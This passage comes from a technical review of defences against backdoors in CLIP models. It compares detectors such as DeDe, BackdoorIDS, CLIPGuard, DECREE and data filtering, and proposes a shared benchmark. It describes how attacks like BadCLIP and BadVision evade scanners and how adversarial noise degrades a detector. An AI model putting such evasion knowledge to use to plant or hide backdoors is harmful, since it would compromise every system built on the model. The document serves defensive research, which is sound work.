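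The outcome also depends on how researchers adapt DECREE to score individual images. Chen, Gui and colleagues also did this, by a procedure they do not describe, and report an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of 0.95 for the Carlini and Terzis attack. AUPRC summarises what share of flagged images are really triggered as the detector catches more of the triggered ones. Guessing would score about 0.5 if half the images were triggered, as the results suggest they were.

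### Where DeDe fails

Other researchers have found DeDe much less reliable. In *BackdoorIDS*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained DeDe's decoder on unrelated images and compared DeDe with their own detector. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | Encoder | DeDe: caught | DeDe: false alarms | BackdoorIDS: caught | BackdoorIDS: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18 | 89.0 | 18.5 | 95.8 | 17.4 |
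| DRUPE | ResNet-34 | 69.9 | 20.9 | 82.8 | 19.2 |
| BadCLIP | CLIP ResNet-50 | 70.2 | 25.3 | 93.1 | 28.4 |
| BadCLIP | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 55.1 | 28.0 | 95.8 | 25.8 |
| BadVision | CLIP ViT-L | 7.0 | 29.7 | 97.0 | 23.8 |

On BadVision, DeDe flagged clean images about four times as often as triggered ones. Huang, Li and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the photographs, which makes reconstruction less accurate.

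Chen, Gui and colleagues tested DeDe on seven attacks using 224 × 224 pixel images and got AUPRCs between 0.46 and 0.73. They attribute these scores to the resolution, because larger images are harder to rebuild and pixel differences then reflect content less well. They say the original tests used 64 × 64 images, but Hou and colleagues report 32 × 32 for most encoders and 224 × 224 for CLIP. Resolution alone therefore cannot explain why the AUPRC was only 0.59 for the Carlini and Terzis attack, which DeDe had detected perfectly in the original tests. However, Hou and colleagues enlarged small pictures for their CLIP illustrations. If they did the same in the tests, the images had little fine detail and were easier to rebuild.

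Small triggers are also harder for DeDe to detect, possibly because the visible patches give the decoder enough information to reconstruct the original picture with little use of the embedding. In an experiment with 32 × 32 images of traffic signs, reducing the trigger size to 4 lowered DeDe's AUC to 0.824, although the attack still succeeded 96% of the time.

DEFUSE avoids both problems by giving only the embedding, without any patches, to a diffusion model, which generates an image from it. It uses a separate encoder, DINOv2, to compare the content of the generated image with that of the original, instead of comparing their pixels. Its AUPRC was between 0.81 and 0.96 across the seven attacks. An attacker who added noise optimised to fool the detector reduced its AUC to 0.78, and adding random noise to the incoming images raised it back to 0.90.

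BackdoorIDS requires no training. It divides an image into 256 squares and covers them in random order, computing a new embedding each time, until three quarters of the image is hidden. A clean image's embedding changes gradually, while a triggered image's embedding hardly changes until enough of the trigger is covered, and then changes abruptly. The method groups the embeddings by similarity and flags the image if they form more than one cluster.

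This takes about 0.2 seconds per image for CLIP, but it also rejects many clean images. If each of these false alarms counts as an error, the accuracy of the ViT-B/32 model falls from 61.39% to 46.92%. Dividing the image into 64 larger squares lowers the false alarm rate on that model to 6.67%, but also lowers the detection rate to 86.4%.

### CLIPGuard: painting over the suspicious region

Rejecting an image is unnecessary if the defender can remove the trigger from it. CLIPGuard, which Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) propose in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, tries to do this using only CLIP's embeddings and similarity scores. It has no access to the model's weights, gradients or logits (a classifier's raw output scores). It works in four steps:

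1. Divide the image into a grid, cover one cell at a time, and measure how far the embedding moves.
2. Use SAM, a general model for outlining objects, to find distinct regions in the cells that moved it most.
3. Fill in each region with plausible background and score the effect of removing it.
4. Keep the replacements for regions that score above a threshold, and send the cleaned image to CLIP.

The score for a region s combines two effects:

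$$\mathrm{Score}(s)=\alpha\,\lVert f(\hat x_s)-f(x)\rVert_2+\frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{t\in T}\big(\mathrm{Sim}(x,t)-\mathrm{Sim}(\hat x_s,t)\big)$$

Here x̂_s is the image with the region filled in, f is the image encoder, and T contains the k captions that best matched the original image. The weights α and β balance how far the embedding moves against how much its similarity to those captions drops. Removing a trigger should sharply change both the embedding and the similarity.

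Removing a dog's head from a photograph of a dog could have the same effect, so the method depends on its thresholds. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy say the threshold for grid cells depends on the dataset, but do not explain how a defender without clean images would set it. They also do not report how often CLIPGuard alters clean images, so the loss of accuracy is the only indication of this damage.

They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 models with 10% of the training images poisoned. Their test sets were STL-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives averages in percent. The first two rows cover BadNets, Blended, a physical-object trigger and a label-consistent attack. The last three rows omit the label-consistent attack.

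| Test | ASR before | ASR after | CA before | CA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10, four attacks | 98.41 | 3.22 | 90.04 | 83.95 |
| ImageNet subset, four attacks | 98.07 | 4.18 | 58.26 | 54.69 |
| ImageNet subset, single target | 97.46 | 4.87 | 58.95 | 57.76 |
| ImageNet subset, many targets | 87.44 | 5.82 | 55.27 | 55.74 |
| ImageNet subset, no fixed target | 81.63 | 4.38 | 57.62 | 57.14 |

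BadCLIP's attack success rate was 3.34% on STL-10 and 2.13% on the ImageNet subset. These are very good results for a defense that cannot change the model, but there are several reasons for caution.

The paper reports the clean accuracy for the physical trigger with a single target as 52.37% in one table and 58.37% in another. Using the lower figure would reduce the average from 57.76% to 55.76%. An accuracy near 58% is also strangely low for ten classes, and is close to what OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP achieves on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

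At least five ASR figures in the comparison with other defences match, to the decimal, those that Singh and colleagues published for ResNet-50 models. One is the 42.4% that remained after PAR for the striped patch, which appears here as the result for the physical trigger. If these figures came from the earlier paper, the comparison mixes different encoders and test sets. ABD, a fine-tuning method, is also wrongly described as detecting backdoors from activation patterns.

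CLIPGuard reduced Blended's ASR to 5.92%, which is hard to explain because Blended's trigger covers the whole image, so filling in one region leaves the rest of the trigger in place. BackdoorIDS relies on such triggers continuing to work when part of the image is hidden. CLIPGuard may have replaced a large part of each image, and reporting the replaced area would show whether it did.

On an RTX 4090, CLIPGuard with an 8 × 8 grid took 0.16 seconds per image on STL-10 and 0.95 seconds on the ImageNet subset. A 4 × 4 grid cut the ImageNet time to 0.54 seconds, but the ASR rose from 3.14% to 10.87% in the test with misleading text written on images. With the 8 × 8 grid, the first step alone needs 65 embeddings per image, which could be expensive if the defender pays an online service for each embedding.

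### What flagged and unflagged images imply about the model

DeDe detects a mismatch between an image and its embedding, which requires both a trigger and an encoder that reacts to it. A white square on a photograph should not cause a large error if it has little effect on the encoder's output. A correctly flagged image is therefore evidence of a backdoor in the model as well as a trigger in the image. Hou and colleagues do not report DeDe's scores for an encoder without a backdoor, so the strength of this evidence is unknown.

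A single flag is weak evidence that an image carries a trigger, because false alarms are common. If one image in 10,000 carried a trigger and BackdoorIDS had the error rates measured for BadCLIP on ViT-B/32, it would flag about 2,688 clean images for each triggered one it caught.

A defender could test the suspicious region further by copying it onto unrelated pictures. If the model then assigns most of them to the same class, the region works as a trigger. Testing the same pictures on a trusted CLIP model would help show whether the effect is specific to the suspect model. Written words can mislead CLIP models that were never poisoned, so CLIPGuard's success against misleading text is not evidence that it found a backdoor.

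A long run of unflagged images does not clear the model, because the attacker decides when to use the trigger. If a share p of incoming images carries it and the detector catches a share r of those, the chance of catching none among n independent images is

$$(1-pr)^n$$

If one image in 100,000 carries the trigger and the detector catches 85% of triggered images, the chance of detecting no triggered image is still 43% after 100,000 images. If the attacker has not yet sent the trigger, the chance is 100%, however many images the defender checks.

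## Why the scores cannot be set side by side, and what can be compared

DECREE's AUC of 0.998 measures how well it ranks the 444 encoders that Feng and colleagues tested. DAO's AUC of 0.9986 measures how well it ranks the 2.3 million training pairs that Huang and colleagues scored. The similar figures don't show that the methods are equally good, because a method could be perfect at one of these tasks and useless for the other.

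The sizes of the two tests are also misleading. All the poisoned pairs behind the 0.9986 figure carry the same patch, so for predicting whether DAO will detect a new attack, the test provides one example, not 2.3 million. When Huang and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, DAO's AUC for this patch fell to 0.953, a drop far larger than the gap between the two headline figures.

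The table adds Adversarial Backdoor Defense (ABD), which has no AUC at all.

| | DECREE | ABD | Outlier filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thing judged | One trained image encoder | Nothing (it changes a CLIP model) | Each image-caption pair in a training set |
| What the defender must hold | The encoder's weights and some clean images | The model's weights, clean pairs (250,000 in the tests) and, for one loss term, a normal encoder | The whole training set and enough compute to train two models |
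| Route of attack in the main tests | Further training of a clean encoder | Further training of a public CLIP model on partly poisoned pairs | Poisoned pairs in the data for training from scratch |
| Output | A score and a verdict | A repaired model | A ranking of all pairs |
| Metric | AUC and error rates over encoders | ASR and CA before and after | AUC over pairs, then ASR and CA after retraining |
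| Next step | Reject or repair a flagged encoder | Use the repaired model | Delete the top of the ranking and retrain |

### Nearly equal AUCs, very different alarms

Unlike AUC, the share of alarms that are correct depends on how common the positive cases are. Three quarters of the encoders in DECREE's test had a backdoor, while one pair in 10,000 was poisoned in DAO's.

At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, 2.3 million pairs include about 230 poisoned ones. An AUC of 0.9986 means that, on average, about 3,200 clean pairs (0.14%) rank above a poisoned pair. Huang and colleagues removed the top 10% of the ranking, or about 230,000 pairs, so at least 99.9% of what they removed was clean. Filtering still succeeded, since the retrained model had no working backdoor.

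For DECREE, let π be the share of encoders with a backdoor, TPR the share of backdoored encoders it catches and FPR the share of clean encoders it flags. The probability that an alarm is correct is

$$P(\text{backdoored}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

DECREE caught 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and flagged 2 of 111 clean ones. In the test itself, 330 of its 332 alarms were therefore correct. If only 1% of encoders had a backdoor, the formula gives

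$$\frac{0.01\times 0.991}{0.01\times 0.991+0.99\times 0.018}\approx 0.36$$

So about 36% of the alarms would be correct.

This figure is very uncertain because it rests on two false alarms. A 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 0.2% to 6.4%, so the share of alarms that are correct could be anywhere from 14% to 82%. Both false alarms also came from small networks trained on CIFAR-10. There were none among the CLIP encoders, so applying the formula to those alone would make every alarm correct. That result is not credible, because the test included only 24 clean CLIP encoders. Their true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%, in which case about 6% of alarms would be correct.

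These intervals assume that false alarms on different encoders are independent, which may not be true. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked for backdoors in CLIP's text encoder and found that OpenAI's official model already behaves in some ways as if it had one. The paper calls this a natural backdoor feature. A scanner that reacts to such a feature could flag many models built from the same weights.

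Their scanner, AMDET, has an F1 score of 89.90% over 3,600 models, which is even harder to compare with an AUC because F1 changes with the mix of clean and backdoored models in the test. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of backdoored models caught). A detector with 90% precision and 90% recall on equal numbers of clean and backdoored models flags 10% of the clean ones. If 1% of models had a backdoor, the same detector would have a precision of about 8% and an F1 of about 15%.

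### What a mistake costs

A filter can be useful even though nearly all its alarms are false, because deleting a clean pair removes only one image and caption out of millions. Huang and colleagues removed a tenth of CC3M, deleting about 1,000 clean pairs for every poisoned pair in the dataset, though some of the deleted pairs were unwanted placeholder pictures.

A false alarm about an encoder makes the defender distrust a whole model. If an equivalent model is available for download, the defender can easily switch to it. Otherwise they have to repair the encoder, probably with some loss of accuracy, or train a new one.

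The consequences of a miss also differ. One poisoned pair left among millions will rarely create a backdoor by itself, but if the scan misses a backdoored encoder, the whole backdoor remains in the encoder and in every system built on it.

A defender can take these costs into account when setting a detector's threshold. If a miss costs C_m and a false alarm costs C_f, the expected cost per case is

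$$\pi\,(1-\mathrm{TPR})\,C_m+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}\,C_f$$

*CLIP-Inspector* suggests a simpler rule for defenders who have a small set of models known to be clean or backdoored, which is to choose the threshold with the largest TPR − FPR, a quantity known as Youden's J. This rule minimises the expected cost only when πC_m equals (1 − π)C_f. If 1% of models had a backdoor, a miss would have to cost 99 times as much as a false alarm. For training pairs at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, it would have to cost 9,999 times as much. The rule is a reasonable default for comparing detectors, but a defender who uses it implicitly assumes a cost ratio.

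Base rates also affect whether it makes sense to scan a model before repairing it. Repairing every downloaded model with ABD would lower clean accuracy by about 5.2 points per model, if clean models lose as much as poisoned ones. The defender could instead scan with DECREE first and repair only the models it flags. At a base rate of 1% and DECREE's test error rates, it would flag about 2.8 models in every 100, and the average loss would fall to about 0.14 points. However, about one model in 11,000 would be backdoored but pass the scan and go unrepaired.

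That looks like a very good trade-off unless the attacker uses BadCLIP, which DECREE missed. The scan would then pass the model with its backdoor intact, whereas ABD would at least have weakened the backdoor. The right order of steps depends on how likely such attacks are, which AUC does not measure.

### The same metric from different starting points

Both ABD and filtering end with a CLIP model, so researchers can measure ASR and CA for each. On the closest pair of attacks, both of which use a small patch, the figures in percent are:

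| | CA before | CA after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABD, BadNets patch | 58.69 | 53.47 | 96.51 | 5.36 |
| Filtering and retraining, patch | 17.0 | 16.2 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

The repaired model's threefold lead in accuracy cannot be attributed to ABD, because that model started from public CLIP weights trained on about 400 million pairs, while the filtered one was trained from scratch on 2.3 million. The last column doesn't show that filtering removes backdoors more thoroughly either, because the two experiments used different patches and poisoning rates. ABD was tested with 1,500 poisoned pairs among 500,000 (0.3%), and filtering with about 230 among 2.3 million (about 0.01%).

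Comparing changes instead of final values helps only a little. Clean accuracy fell by 5.2 points in one case and 0.8 in the other, for unrelated reasons. ABD's loss came almost entirely from plain fine-tuning. The filtered model's loss came from having less training data or from chance differences between training runs. Each figure can be compared with its own control, which is plain fine-tuning for ABD and training on the unfiltered data for the filter.

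The banana model that Bansal and colleagues repaired with CleanCLIP is a closer match for the filtering experiment, since they also trained it from scratch on CC3M. The repair left an ASR of 10.46%, while filtering left an ASR of 0% with a similar loss of accuracy and without needing any pairs known to be clean. This is modest evidence in favour of filtering for someone who has the training data. However, Bansal and colleagues used more than six times as many poisoned pairs, and CleanCLIP did not require a second training run from scratch.

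Huang and colleagues' comparison of filtering, RoCLIP and SafeCLIP is much better. The methods work differently, but their results are comparable because the researchers applied all three to the same poisoned data and measured the ASR of each final model. The main omission from the results table is compute. Filtering involves training twice, and a defender with a fixed compute budget might prefer to use the second run's share for one longer run with a robust method.

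### Does this protect weak methods from criticism?

Researchers regularly leave other families of defence out of their experiments because those defences are designed for a different problem. Huang and colleagues, who class DECREE and ABD as model detection, compare DAO only with methods that work on training data. *CLIP-Inspector* leaves out data-level methods because a customer cannot use them to check whether a delivered model has a backdoor. *Assimilation Matters* adds that a dataset cannot be cleaned when it is private, as it usually is.

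Each of these reasons is sound for the defender described in the paper. But a sceptic could object, I think with some justification, that if each method is judged only on its own question, no method can ever lose. Even within one family of methods, the choice of competitors can make a comparison very easy to win. *CLIP-Inspector* reports an AUC of 0.973 against 0.495 and 0.687 for two older scanners, in a setting where the backdoor leaves both of CLIP's encoders unchanged. One of these scanners, Neural Cleanse, looks for small patches, while the main attack used a faint pattern over the whole image. The result shows that the older scanners do not work in this setting, but it gives only limited evidence of how good the new one is.

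Ranking DECREE and DAO by AUC would not help anyone choose between them, but the difference in their scores is no reason to avoid comparing outcomes. A laboratory that trains its own CLIP model has the data and the weights, so it could filter the data and retrain, or scan the finished model and repair it. It needs to know which approach leaves lower ASR and higher accuracy for the same compute, and an experiment can test that.

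Methods still need to be tested within their own family. When other researchers ran DECREE on BadCLIP and tested DeDe on larger images, they found serious weaknesses that the original papers had not reported. ABD has had no independent test of this kind.

### A common test

The design below is a proposal and does not come from any of the papers. It uses one training run for all three methods. Once a CLIP model has been trained on poisoned data, DECREE can scan one of its encoders, ABD can repair the model, and DAO can use the model's embeddings to score the training pairs.

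1. Take 20 clean datasets of image-caption pairs and make a poisoned copy of each, identical except for a few hundred altered pairs. Vary the trigger, the target and the poisoning rate between copies.
2. Train one CLIP model from scratch on each of the 40 datasets, with the same settings.
3. Scan every encoder with DECREE and record a verdict, using a threshold fixed in advance on other encoders.
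4. Score every training pair with DAO and turn the scores into one verdict per dataset, again by a rule fixed in advance.
5. Apply ABD to all 40 models, and filter and retrain on all 40 datasets, including the clean ones.
6. Compare the errors in the verdicts, the ASR with the attacker's real trigger, clean accuracy on several tasks, total compute and the amount of trusted data that each method used.

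An obvious rule for the fourth step is to count the pairs that score above some threshold and call the dataset poisoned if there are too many. At the threshold where DAO catches 95% of the patched pairs, it would flag about 6,440 pairs in a clean dataset of 2.3 million and about 6,660 in a poisoned one. If each clean pair had the same small chance of being flagged, independently of the rest, the count would vary between datasets with a standard deviation of about 80. Under that assumption, the AUC for telling poisoned datasets from clean ones would be about 0.97.

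Results would be worse on real datasets, because they vary in how many placeholders and other oddities they contain. A few hundred extra placeholders would look just like a few hundred poisoned pairs. A method that ranks pairs with an AUC of 0.9986 can therefore still be mediocre at telling whether a dataset is poisoned.

A better rule would use what the flagged pairs have in common. The defender could group them by caption, search for a small trigger that moves ordinary images towards each repeated caption, and call the dataset poisoned if one works unusually well. Huang and colleagues used roughly this method to get from odd pictures of birthday cakes to a suspected backdoor. Hou and colleagues tried the reverse with DECREE, turning a verdict on an encoder into a score for each image, but it failed.

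The fifth step needs to include clean models and datasets, because most real models are presumably clean and a defence that damages clean models would harm most of those it is used on. The researchers should also record natural backdoors separately from planted ones.

On CC3M, the 40 initial training runs would take about 4,000 GPU hours and the retraining another 4,000. ABD's fine-tuning would add 560 hours and DAO's scoring 40. A large laboratory could provide this much compute, but 20 clean encoders are too few to measure false alarms precisely. Even if DECREE flagged none of them, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%. Lowering this limit to 4% would take about 90 clean encoders.

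Smaller datasets would help, since 300 poisoned pairs also worked in the smallest ones Carlini and Terzis tested. Researchers could train many models on small datasets to estimate the error rates, and a few on larger datasets to check whether the estimates hold. They would have to report the two groups separately, because 300 pairs are a much larger share of a small dataset and DAO depends on poison being rare within each batch.

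The test would also need a group of models that an attacker tampered with after clean training, as in BadEncoder. Their original training data contains no poison, so even a perfect outlier filter would find nothing. The results should show which attacks each method cannot address, because counting this case as a detection error would be unfair to DAO, and leaving it out would mislead users about their protection.

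Parts of such a test already exist. The comparison by Huang and colleagues covers filtering and robust training on the same data. *CLIP-Inspector* applies detection and repair to the same kind of model, CLIP classifiers adapted by prompt tuning. It classified 47 of 50 models correctly (94%), and its repair changed accuracy by no more than about one point. For each of ten datasets, the study used four attacks and a clean version, which implies 40 backdoored models and 10 clean ones. A detector that labelled every model backdoored would have been right 80% of the time, so the AUC is more informative than the detection accuracy. Adding outlier filtering would require the poisoned prompt-tuning data. The customers in this scenario could provide part of it, because they supply the original images.

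### Which method to use

Someone who has only a model's weights cannot use outlier filtering, which needs the training pairs. DECREE is a sensible first check because it is quick and needs few images. Ideally, the user would also run it on clean encoders of the same design for comparison. DECREE does not look for triggers made of words, so a user who relies on CLIP's text encoder would need a separate scan. AMDET takes about five minutes on one RTX 4090 GPU and does not need the training data.

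If either scan raises an alarm, the simplest response is to use another model. If there is no good substitute, the defender can repair the model with clean data from another source. There is currently better evidence for InverTune and GARD than for ABD. Passing the scans is not enough for a high-risk use, because BadCLIP and BadVision can escape DECREE, so repairing the model anyway may be worth the loss of accuracy.

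People who can use a model only through an online service have fewer options, because DECREE needs gradients and repair needs the weights. *Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting*, the published version of the BDetCLIP paper, makes the same point about defences that act during pretraining or fine-tuning. These users can still check incoming images if the service returns embeddings.

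Someone who has a dataset but no model, such as an organisation about to publish one, should filter the dataset, because DECREE and ABD both need a model to work on. Outlier filtering requires training a scoring model first, but everyone who later trains on the cleaned data benefits from that one run. TraceGuard avoids this training by using public encoders.

A developer who has the data and is training the model can combine the methods. The scoring model is a CLIP model trained on the suspect data, so scanning it with DECREE adds very little work. If DECREE flags the model, the developer has reason to look closely at the highest-ranked pairs. The filter is still worth using if the scan finds nothing, because DECREE misses some attacks. The developer can then retrain on the filtered data and scan the new model too.

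If another party supplied both the data and the weights, however, a clean dataset does not prove that the model is clean. The supplier may have tampered with the weights directly or left the poisoned pairs out of the copy it handed over. Deleting poisoned pairs also leaves the existing weights unchanged. Retraining on the filtered data solves both problems because it discards the supplied weights. When retraining is too expensive, the defender has to treat the model like any other download and rely on scanning and repair.

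Many developers fine-tune a public CLIP model on their own data. They should scan the model and filter the data for poisoned pairs before they start. They should also scan the model again afterwards, because Jin and colleagues showed that some backdoors stay dormant until fine-tuning.
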